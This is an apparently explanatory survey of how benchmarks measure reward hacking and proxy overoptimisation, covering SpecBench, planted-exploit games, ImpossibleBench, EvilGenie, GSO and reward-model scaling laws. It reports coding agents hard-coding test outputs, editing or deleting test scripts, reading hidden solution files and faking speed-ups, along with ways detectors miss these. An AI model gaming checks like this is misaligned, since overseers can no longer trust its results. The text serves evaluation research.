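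Zhao and colleagues summarise their runs with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, and the 90th percentile. Suppose eight runs have gaps of 0, 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 65 and 97 points. The ordinary mean is 26.5, the interquartile mean is 12.5 and the 90th percentile is about 75. Their headline finding is that the 90th-percentile gap grows by about 27 points with every tenfold increase in program length. This finding therefore describes the runs with large gaps. Program length explains only about a fifth of the variation.

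They tested three coding agents, Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, and ran OpenCode with several different models. Nearly all came close to full marks on the visible tests, but weaker models had larger gaps. Claude Code's gap averaged 43 to 48 points, depending on the search procedure. The stated total for model charges was $38,904, but the figures for each agent add up to about $33,500.

Much of this gap comes from ordinary failures rather than gaming. Zhao and colleagues inspected some of the programs and found few deliberate exploits. More often, features worked separately but failed together, as in an SQL database that passed 100% of visible tests and 35% of hidden ones. They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and that had not been optimised on SpecBench. Its gap was 14.5 points, mostly because it accepted invalid programs. The gap is a good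 measure of how far visible tests overstate quality, but using it to label individual cases of gaming would misclassify many honest failures.

### Exploits planted on purpose

If the designers plant the exploit themselves, they don't have to infer gaming from a score. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Hack-Verifiable TextArena by adding a simulated file system to 21 text games and hiding exploits in it.

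In Wordle, for example, the agent has to guess a five-letter word that is stored in one of the files. Every action passes through monitoring software, which records a hack as soon as the agent reads that file. The agent can also find the game's source code, where Roth and colleagues planted a bug that makes the game accept guesses that are too short and fill in the missing letters correctly. In two-player games, the agent can read the opponent's instructions or edit a file that the game adds to the opponent's input every turn.

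Twelve models played three games in a row per trajectory. The hack rate is the share of trajectories with at least one hack.

| Planted exploit | Games | Average hack rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| File with the solution | 13 | 12.7% | 0% to 56.3% |
| Bug in the game's code | 5 (all among the 13) | 34.8% | 8% to 50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 8 | 17.5% | 0% to 60% |
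| Editing the opponent's input | 8 | 3.8% | 0% to 31.4% |

GPT-5.4 had the lowest average hacking rate across the four exploits, at 8.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest, at 28.5%. The rates for single exploits are coarse; with five games and five trajectories per game, one trajectory changes a model's rate for the planted bug by four percentage points. In separate experiments with five of the models, harder games generally led to more hacking, and explicitly forbidding it reduced the rate, but not to zero.

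The log reliably shows what the agent did, but not why. The Wordle prompt doesn't forbid reading other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may open one out of curiosity, or that a weak model may trigger a bug by mistake. They argue that most hacks are deliberate, because some models wrote about breaking the rules before doing so and because a model that had hacked once almost always did it again. Repetition is good evidence that the later hacks were deliberate but weak evidence about the first, and a single hack is enough to count the whole trajectory as hacked.

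The rates also depend on how well the designers hide the exploit. Roth and colleagues tried several levels of concealment, from stating the file's location in the prompt to encrypting the file, and hacking became less common as the exploit became harder to reach. The 12.7% rate therefore reflects both the models and the particular arrangement of files.

### Tests that contradict the task

ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes gaming self-evident in another way. It takes problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest programming problems, and SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, and changes the tests so that they are wrong or contradict one another. Suppose a problem asks for the larger of two numbers, and the altered test expects 3 for the inputs 3 and 8. A correct program returns 8 and fails. The agent can pass only by writing a special case for that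 test or changing the test itself.

Reported cheating rates vary widely. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports that, with a full set of tools, GPT-5 cheated on about 0% of the altered LiveCodeBench problems and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 5%. Khalifa and colleagues cite rates of up to 76% for frontier models on more realistic variants. A single rate therefore can't characterise a model without a description of the tasks and tools.

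Some of the gaming can also be interpreted differently. Gabor and colleagues point out that in many of the recorded cases, especially with models not made by OpenAI, the agent corrected the faulty test. This was disobedience, because the agents had been told not to touch the tests, but a good programmer without that instruction might do the same. Failed attempts to cheat don't count. Shetty and Jain (2025), from the team behind the code-optimisation benchmark GSO, object that contradictory tasks show whether models exploit bad specifications, not whether they exploit hard, realistic problems.

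Faulty tests also occur naturally, however. Gabor and colleagues found nine LiveCodeBench problems with tests that accept only one of several correct answers or violate the problem statement. GPT-5 hard-coded the expected outputs instead of computing them for four of the nine problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for three. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more likely to hard-code a correct alternative answer than a wrong one, but nine problems are too few to test that idea.

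### Human review and its cheaper substitutes

The same nine problems belong to EvilGenie, a benchmark that Gabor and colleagues made from 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. EvilGenie puts the visible tests and the script that runs them in the agent's working folder, where the agent can read and edit them. Gabor and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared three automatic methods with human review.

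The first method held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten tests, and flagged any program that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. The second gave a language model the problem and the final code and asked whether the code was legitimate. The third flagged changes to the test files. People then examined 27 cases, which included the flagged submissions and some that the GPT-5 judge had classed as heuristics. A heuristic here is a program that handles some inputs properly and guesses the rest, which Gabor and colleagues count as misaligned but not as reward hacking.

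Clear reward hacking was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. Codex hard-coded answers for 0.7% of them and Claude Code for 2.1%. Gemini CLI hard-coded none but edited the test script once. Claude Code also submitted heuristics for 20.7% of the problems.

**Held-out tests.** Across all 154 problems, 14 submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks and three were heuristics. The other four were honest attempts. Three of these were correct but too slow, and one missed an unusual case. Held-out tests missed three heuristics by Claude Code that passed every test. They also couldn't catch hard-coded solutions that failed the visible tests, including some by Claude Code.

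Among the model judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors on the problems with sound tests, while GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. All three made mistakes on the nine ambiguous problems, where GPT-5 had two false alarms and two misses. Only 12 of the 308 submissions used to compare the judges were true cases, so the ranking of the best judges means little.

**File-edit checks** found Gemini's edit and five cases in which it deleted the test script after passing. They can't detect hard-coding, because it leaves the test files unchanged. Gemini's solution was correct even with the original test script, but Gabor and colleagues classed the edit as reward hacking because it also removed the time limit. Under a rule like Countdown-Code's, which depends only on whether the final answer is right, the submission would have counted as honest.

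Held-out tests added little because they came from the same pool as the visible ones. A heuristic that gives the right output for 95% of that pool has about a 60% chance of passing ten more tests drawn from it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). SpecBench's hidden tests reveal more because they combine features that the visible tests treat separately. On problems with sound tests, the held-out tests also flagged honest submissions, which the judge correctly cleared. Held-out tests are still useful as a quick first filter, since no hard-coded solution to a problem with sound tests passed all of them.

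Shetty and Jain found the same weakness in a more realistic setting. GSO asks models to speed up real codebases and uses correctness tests to check that the code still works. For each patch, they gave GPT-5 the tests, an expert's patch and a written rubric, asked several times whether the model's patch was a hack, and took the majority answer. On average, GPT-5 classed about 30% of attempts as hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. If both averages cover the same attempts, the tests caught only about 12 of every 30 hacks.

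The models faked speed-ups by storing the results of earlier calls, fitting their code to the test inputs or removing features. Such a patch can return the right output on every test, so correctness tests can miss it. GSO's requirement that a patch achieve 95% of the expert's speed improvement removed many of the cruder tricks. The hack labels come from a model, which Shetty and Jain tuned by checking hundreds of the hacks it had detected. Those checks reveal false alarms but not the hacks the model missed.

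### The gold standard is also a proxy

The main objection to these standards is that none of them is the true objective. Leike and colleagues call their score for Safe Interruptibility an imperfect approximation that can fail if the agent knows beforehand whether it will be interrupted. Zhao and colleagues warn that a small gap doesn't prove a program correct, because the hidden tests are finite too. A benchmark that uses such a standard would only compare one proxy with another, and a detector could score well by reproducing the standard's mistakes.

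A gold standard can be useful without being perfect. It has to be closer to the goal than the proxy is, and nobody should optimise on it. Leaving it out of optimisation keeps its errors from becoming much more common, but even using the hidden score to choose between models weakens this protection.

Designers can also measure a limit on the remaining error. Suppose a detector agrees with the gold standard on 90% of cases, and the gold standard agrees with expert reviewers on 95%. Judging the detector against the experts instead can change whether it is right only on the 5% of cases where the gold standard and the experts differ, so its agreement with the experts is between 85% and 95%. If a second detector scores 87% against the same gold standard, the benchmark can't settle which detector is better, because the experts might rank them the other way round.

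To estimate the 5%, designers can give the experts a random sample, which must include trajectories that the gold standard labels honest. Suppose the standard labels 100 of 1,000 trajectories as gamed and 900 as honest. The experts review 50 from the first group and confirm that 45 are gamed, then review 100 from the second and find 2 that are gamed. Scaled up to all 1,000 trajectories, this gives an estimated 90 gamed trajectories that the standard caught and 18 that it missed, so it caught about 83% of them.

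Most of the uncertainty comes from the two missed trajectories found in the sample of 100. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%, or from 2 to 63 missed trajectories out of 900. Even if the count of 90 caught were exact, the share caught could be anywhere from 59% to 98%. Checking more of the flagged cases would hardly narrow this range, although reviewers most naturally look at those.

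A clean sample also leaves room for error. If experts check n cases and find no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate a clean sample comes up one time in twenty. In EvilGenie, people examined 27 of the 462 submissions and spot-checked some of the rest. If they had spot-checked 50 and found no misses, the rate could still be 6%, or about 26 missed cases among the other 435. Gabor and colleagues consider such misses unlikely, and they may well be right, but a larger random sample would let them put a numerical limit on the miss rate.

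These bounds hold only for the kind of cases in the sample, and designers have to measure them again when a new model behaves in new ways. The bounds also depend on the judgement of the experts, who disagree on borderline cases. Designers can check the experts against a more demanding test, such as long use of the software. This lets them estimate the error at each step instead of leaving a general doubt, though it doesn't remove the objection.

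When a benchmark uses planted exploits, the cases of most concern, those its designers didn't foresee, may never appear in the log. Designers plant exploits that they can think of and that their software can recognise, so the unforeseen ones are probably harder to find. A detector that finds nine out of ten planted exploits would therefore probably find a smaller share of the unforeseen ones.

Results for one planted exploit don't predict results for another. GPT-5.4-mini never read a hidden solution, but it used a planted bug in 40% of trajectories. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of using planted bugs, at 8%, but it edited its opponent's input in 31.4% of trajectories. Seven of the twelve models never edited their opponent's input.

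An unforeseen exploit can also make a model look better. Roth and colleagues report how often each model wins without hacking, and a win through a bug they didn't know about would count towards that figure. They assume that the original games have no exploitable bugs and advise against using the method in complex environments that have them. Experts could test this assumption by reading a random sample of the wins with no logged hack. If they read 300 and found no exploit, the share of such wins that involved one would probably be below 1%.

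## Making the optimiser stronger and measuring what the proxy withstands

With a gold standard in hand, designers can measure resilience directly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how to do this for language models, and later researchers have built on their design. The general procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the proxy and the gold standard, and keep the gold standard out of the optimisation.
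2. Choose an optimiser and a range of strengths that goes beyond the strongest setting anyone plans to use.
3. Raise the strength in steps, and at each step record the average proxy and gold values on the same set of tasks.
4. Plot both values against strength and find the turning point. If the gold value is still rising at the last step, report that the turning point lies beyond the range.
5. Repeat the run with new random seeds, and then with other optimisers.

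The averages matter because results on single tasks are erratic. Gao and colleagues asked a model "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and selected the answer with the highest proxy score from increasingly large samples. The top-scoring answer was a sponge among 10 answers, a tornado among 100 and a pothole among 30,000. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 to 0.95, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34, then rose to 0.55. The curve was smooth only when scores were averaged over many prompts.

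Even an average curve has some noise, so its highest point is partly luck. Reading the turning point and the peak value off the same data will therefore overstate the peak a little. An experimenter can avoid this by finding the turning point on half of the tasks and measuring the gold value there on the other half.

### Best-of-n sampling and KL divergence

The simplest optimiser is best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The experimenter draws n answers to a prompt from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n makes the optimiser stronger.

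One pool of answers can be used to test every n up to the pool's size. Suppose a pool holds four answers with gold values of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, listed from the lowest proxy score to the highest. Four answers form six pairs. The last answer has the higher proxy score in three of them, the third in two and the second in one, so the average gold value for best-of-2 is (3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5)/6 = 0.483. The same calculation gives 0.425 for a single answer, 0.375 for best-of-3 and 0.2 for best-of-4, so the turning point is n = 2.

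To put sampling and training on one axis, researchers usually measure how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the starting model's. Write π(y) for the probability that the optimised model gives answer y, and π₀(y) for the starting model's probability. The KL divergence is

KL = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible answers and the unit is the nat. If a model starts out giving two answers equally often and ends up giving the first 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.37 nats.

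For best-of-n there is a formula. Let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers it has density n uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence is the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) over that density. The average of ln u is −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives about 0.64 nats at n = 4, 3.17 at n = 64 and 5.93 at n = 1,024. It is exact only if answers practically never tie or repeat, so Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats it as an upper bound. If a model gives only two answers, equally often, even a million samples can't move it by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

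KL divergence counts every change in the outputs, whether or not it affects the score. Suppose a model used to begin one answer in a thousand with a certain word, and training makes it begin every answer that way. That alone adds ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, more than best-of-1,024 sampling does, yet it may change neither the proxy nor the gold value. But a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal even if it adds little KL divergence.

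Equal KL doesn't mean equal optimisation strength across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows only with ln n. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, although reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

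### A reward model as the gold standard

Gold-scoring thousands of answers per prompt would be far too expensive with human judges, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. This gold-standard model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels to serve as proxies. In other runs they varied the amount of training data.

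They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and fitted a curve to the gold score for each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let a and b be positive numbers fitted to the data. The square root is convenient because the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to it. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the turning point:

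| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold gain over the starting model | d(a − b d) | d(a − b ln d) |
| Slope | a − 2b d | a − b − b ln d |
| Turning point, in d | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold gain at the turning point | a²/(4b) | b e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gain back to zero, in d | a/b | e^(a/b) |

(One caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the position of the maximum and not its height.)

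With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain falls to zero at d = 5, or 25 nats. Reaching that point would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, too many to sample in practice, so the far end of the best-of-n curve is an extrapolation.

With the same values of a and b, the other formula would put the turning point at about 2,980 nats, so these values can't be compared between methods. Gao and colleagues also note that the reinforcement learning curve probably fails near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

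The peak in the worked example is quite flat. The gain is 1.2 at both 4 and 9 nats, so anything from about 150 to 22,000 samples gets within 4% of the best result. Users therefore don't need to choose the number of samples precisely, but a benchmark will have trouble locating the turning point, because a little noise can shift the measured value a long way. Turning points calculated from fitted curves are also sensitive to small errors in b. If the true b is 0.18 instead of 0.2, the best-of-n turning point moves from 6.25 to 7.7 nats. For reinforcement learning with a = 1, reducing b from 0.5 to 0.45 moves it from 7.4 to 11.5 nats.

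Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). This was a fairly demanding test, and the curve predicted the new results well.

Larger reward models withstood optimisation better, with b falling smoothly as their size increased. More training data also helped, but reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The size of the language model being optimised mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. This comparison covers only two sizes.

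Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the model close to its starting point. In these experiments the penalty did not measurably change the gold score at a given KL, so it worked much like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

They interpret the two constants using Goodhart's law. If a is smaller than the slope of the proxy score, the difference reflects regressional error, which wastes effort but doesn't reverse the gain. The b term mostly reflects extremal error, which grows as answers move away from those the proxy was trained on. An adversarial effect, in which the model deliberately manipulates its evaluator, probably didn't occur, because the models were too weak. They therefore advise against extrapolating the curves to much more capable systems.

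The design also does not measure the difference between the gold model and what people want. The proxy and gold models have the same architecture, so they may share mistakes that no amount of optimisation in this set-up would reveal. The measured resilience is therefore probably too high, but estimating by how much would require human labels.

### Dropping the reward model and adding data

Instead of training a separate reward model, many developers now use direct alignment methods, which train the language model itself on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on a summarisation task, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven settings of the KL constraint. The gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to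 the one in the dataset.

Performance still rose and then fell as KL increased. With a loose constraint, most runs performed best after a quarter of the training data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest declined little or not at all under IPO, one of the methods. Model size mattered more here than in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, perhaps because in direct alignment the language model also serves as the reward model.

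Gao's reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But Gao's best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well, and the two curves imply quite different declines. The gain vanishes at four times the turning point's KL on the best-of-n curve and at e² ≈ 7.4 times on the reinforcement learning curve. Benchmark designers should therefore be wary of extrapolating a fitted curve beyond the last measurement.

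Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how resilience depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, the gold values of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a random fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove that the average gold gain is at most

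σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The K term is a general limit on how good an answer a policy can pick without moving far from its starting point. The M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

For example, if p is 1% and M is 10,000, then ln(1 + 2pM) is 5.3, and optimising beyond that many nats, or about 550 samples, can't raise the ceiling. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit rises to 7.6 nats, or about 5,400 samples. In this model, ten times the data supports roughly ten times the sampling. Because p is a stylised quantity whose value nobody knows for a real dataset, the rule is more useful for planning how a budget should grow than for setting the initial budget.

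Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold gain from best-of-n, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The first two are too close to show which logarithmic form is correct for that proxy. For the two larger proxies, with noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √(ln M).

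Returns are slow in practice, because √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as the data grow five-hundredfold. The law describes how high the peak can be, but not how steeply the gold value falls after it. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from fixed pools without training any policies, and they list human preferences and policy training as future work.

### How often the true value drops, and why

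Karwowski and colleagues asked how common the fall is outside language models. They generated thousands of small decision problems, including grid worlds, trees and problems with random transitions, in which they could compute the true reward of any policy. For each problem they drew two reward functions at random, called one the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. They strengthened the optimisation by shrinking a term that keeps the policy random.

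The paper's main measure is the *normalised drop height*. It rescales the true reward so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then subtracts the highest value reached during optimisation from the value at full optimisation. If the true reward peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.5, the result is −0.3. The paper describes a drop as a value above zero, but the number as defined is never positive, so only its size matters here.

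The true reward dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. The rewards were random, and the proxies ranged from near copies of the true reward to almost unrelated functions, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop geometrically. As in the theorem by Skalse and colleagues, average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Plotted by these frequencies, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward increases steadily in a fixed direction. An optimiser moves in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, then moves along that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, the first stretch raises both rewards, but moving along the face may lower the true reward.

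Suppose a video site shows documentaries, quarrels and music, each a third of the time. Documentaries have a value of 1 for watch time and 2 for satisfaction, quarrels have 2 and 1, and music has 0 for both. The fastest way to raise watch time is to replace music with quarrels.

| Stage | Documentaries | Quarrels | Music | Watch time | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
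| No music left | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Full optimisation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Once the music has run out, the only way to raise watch time further is to replace documentaries with quarrels, and each replacement lowers satisfaction. Satisfaction falls because the optimiser has run out of harmless ways to raise the proxy, not because the proxy has changed. Satisfaction can range from 0 to 2, so the drop of 0.33 has a normalised height of 0.17.

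A drop of this kind happens only if the angle between the rewards (here 60 degrees) is larger than the angle between the proxy's direction and a line perpendicular to the face (here 30 degrees). A proxy closer to the true reward is therefore less likely to cause a drop. Each further face slows the proxy's rise, which makes a drop more likely as optimisation goes on.

The slowing can also serve as a warning. If designers know that the angle between the rewards is at most θ, they can stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its initial maximum. In the example, the gain falls to half its initial rate when the music runs out. This is below sin 60°, which is about 0.87, so the rule stops the optimiser there, exactly at the peak. The rule prevented drops in all of the experiments, but it often stopped early and lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average,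 depending on the type of environment. Designers also need some knowledge of the true objective to bound the angle.

### Choosing a summary number

Karwowski and colleagues considered four alternatives to the drop height. The first multiplies the areas under the true-reward curve before and after its peak. The second compares those two parts of the curve with the curve of a policy trained on the true reward. The third measures how consistently the true reward rises before the peak and falls after it, and the fourth measures how steeply. All five measures correlated strongly, so Karwowski and colleagues kept the drop height, which is the simplest.

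This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because all five measures register the same thing by design, a rise followed by a fall. Measures of different things can disagree completely. The three invented proxies below follow the best-of-n curve in a test that goes up to 9 nats, or about 22,000 samples. In each case, the proxy score is a·d, and the area is measured under the gold curve plotted against d.

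| Proxy | a | b | Turning point | Peak gold gain | Drop by 9 nats | Gap at 9 nats | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | 0.2 | 0.02 | beyond 9 nats | 0.42 at the last step | 0 | 0.18 | 0.7 |
| Moderate | 1 | 0.2 | 6.25 nats | 1.25 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Steep | 2 | 0.5 | 4 nats | 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The faint proxy ranks best and the steep one worst on turning point, drop and gap, but the order is reversed on peak gain and area. The steep proxy gives the highest gold value at every strength tested, even after its own turning point, so a leaderboard based on turning points would put the worst choice for this range first.

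The comparison also depends on the range tested. Beyond about 11 nats the moderate proxy overtakes the steep one, and in a test up to 25 nats the two would have the same area. A user who can stop the optimiser at will should care most about the height of the peak, and needs the turning point to know when to stop. Someone who can't control how hard others will optimise should look at the gold value at the strongest plausible setting. No single number is enough for both users, so a benchmark should include the curves and the range tested.

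### Rare errors and strong selection

The curves describe averages over a whole run. When selection is very strong, the result depends on the rare answers that the proxy overrates most. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies this with a proxy equal to the goal plus an error, mostly assuming the error is independent of the goal. The effect of strong selection then depends on the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

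A simplified case shows why. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true value of 1, and half are bad, with a true value of 0. An answer with a proxy score of m is either good with an error of m − 1 or bad with an error of m. Its chance of being good depends on how much more common an error of m − 1 is than an error of m.

| Distribution of the error | Good at score 2 | Good at score 5 | Good at score 10 | Good at score 100 |
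|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Exponential, with density e^(−x) | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Power law, with density proportional to x^(−3.5) from 1 upwards | 92% | 69% | 59% | 51% |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is thousands of times rarer than an error of 9, so a high score is strong evidence of a good answer. With exponential errors, the ratio between the frequencies of errors one unit apart is always e, about 2.7, and pushing the score higher eventually stops helping. With power-law errors, that ratio approaches 1 as errors grow, so errors of 99 and 100 are about equally common. A very high score is then almost no evidence of quality, and stronger selection loses the benefit of moderate selection.

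El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove corresponding results for when the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential or power-law, and for when the goal and the error are both normally distributed. With power-law errors, the goal rises and then falls back to the average of unselected answers.

The fall can begin early. For power-law errors and a bounded goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting less than about the top 14% may do harm even when proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. These figures depend on how the goal is distributed. When the goal also follows a power law, but with a thinner tail than the error's, harm appeared in one of their examples only when selecting about one in four million. If the goal has the thicker tail, harder selection makes the proxy more informative, because extreme scores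 then come mostly from answers of extreme quality.

They also tried log-normal errors numerically. The goal's value rose, fell, and then rose again to a higher level than before. They caution that the computation may be unreliable. But if such curves exist, an experimenter who stops at the first fall would mistake a temporary dip for the turning point.

Independence is a strong assumption. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that, without it, selection can drive the goal down without limit if the worst outcomes also have the most extreme errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give an example in which even the tail's effect reverses. Low-quality items tend to have larger errors, and the expected goal among items scoring above a high threshold m falls roughly as 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a thinner tail. At a threshold of 10, with the error's scale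 set to 1, that is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4. The thinner tail lowers the expected goal more because a large error is then stronger evidence of a very poor item.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also distinguish a proxy that has stopped being informative from one that does harm. When goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring items shrinks to zero, yet the goal keeps rising. They call this case *benign*, but a benchmark that tracked only that correlation would wrongly flag it as harmful.

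Designers have to apply strong selection to learn reliably how a proxy behaves under it, because inspecting ordinary outputs can miss rare errors. If one answer in 60,000 has an enormous error, a sample of 1,000 answers has less than a 2% chance of containing it, while best-of-60,000 will find one on most prompts.

### Why one optimiser is not enough

An optimiser can train a model's weights, select among its outputs, or rewrite its prompt. Wahi compares the three with an exact calculation on an invented system with five possible outputs. One proxy overrates two poor outputs that the system rarely produces before optimisation, and another overrates a worthless output that it initially produces half the time. Wahi models training by reweighting the outputs freely, and prompt rewriting by reweighting them in one fixed direction, up to a limit.

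The average true value starts at 0.31. Wahi's definitions give the following results:

| Optimiser | Proxy that overrates rare outputs: peak | Same proxy: strongest setting | Proxy that overrates a common output: strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reweighting | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n, up to n = 4,096 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Limited reweighting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The proxy that overrates rare outputs would seem resilient to a designer who tested it only with limited reweighting. Under best-of-n, however, the true value peaks at n = 8 and then falls below its starting point. Limiting the reweighting doesn't help with the proxy that overrates a common output, because even weak optimisation favours that output. Best-of-2 already cuts the true value from 0.31 to 0.18. A resilience score therefore applies only to a particular pairing of proxy and optimiser. The calculation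 doesn't show which method is riskier in general, since the formula for limited reweighting only loosely resembles what a real prompt does.

Wahi reports a production case in which an automatic change to a prompt raised the share of explanations that a model judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured. The system's precision at finding defects, its actual job, did not change. A short edit can thus change behaviour a great deal, so capping prompt length does not cap KL. A benchmark that includes prompt optimisation should measure how much the outputs change as well as the amount of text.

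Distance from the starting policy is a poor guide to the size of the gap. In another of Wahi's examples, the starting policy produces three outputs with equal probability and the proxy overrates one of them by one point, so the average gap is 0.33. A policy 0.28 nats away that produces the overrated output less often has a gap of 0.15, while a policy only 0.013 nats away that produces it more often has a gap of 0.40.

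These gaps are comparable only because the proxies and true values share a scale. Suppose one proxy is always 5 points above the true value. Its gap is 5, but it ranks every output correctly, so raising it always raises the true value. Another proxy with a gap of 0.5 might rank the worst output first. Subtracting the starting model's gap removes a constant offset, but the result still depends on the proxy's units.

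Gao and colleagues dealt with this by setting every reward model's average score for the starting policy to zero, scaling the gold scores to a variance of 1, and calibrating the proxies against the gold model's labels. This makes gaps comparable within their study, but not with gaps from a benchmark that uses a different gold standard. The turning point and the gold value at each optimisation strength don't depend on the proxy's units, so they are safer to compare between proxies if the optimiser, starting model and gold standard are the same.

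## Whether static accuracy tests predict resilience

Running an optimiser against every candidate proxy takes a lot of compute. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) needed over 500,000 model calls to trace each reward model's behaviour under best-of-n sampling, because it used 1,024 answers to each of 500 maths problems. Reinforcement learning also requires training a new policy for each proxy. Developers therefore usually compare reward models on a static test, which is a fixed set of labelled answers.

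In the usual format, each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The reward model scores the two answers separately and passes the item if the better one scores higher. Accuracy is the share of items passed, so random scores give 50%. RewardBench, the most widely used test, has this format. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) sets one correct answer against three wrong ones on most of its 1,865 prompts, which lowers the chance level to 25%.

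Accuracy weights all errors equally, but an optimiser favours the answers the proxy scores highest, so errors among those answers do far more damage than errors elsewhere.

### Two proxies with 90% accuracy

Suppose a model has 20 possible answers to a prompt, with true values from 1 to 20. Proxy A puts the best answer last but ranks the rest correctly, while Proxy B puts the worst answer first and ranks the rest correctly. Of the 190 possible pairs of answers, each proxy gets the 19 that include its misplaced answer wrong and the other 171 right, so both have an accuracy of 90%.

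Under best-of-n sampling from these 20 answers, without repeats, the average true value of the chosen answer is:

| n | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| 8 | 17.7 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
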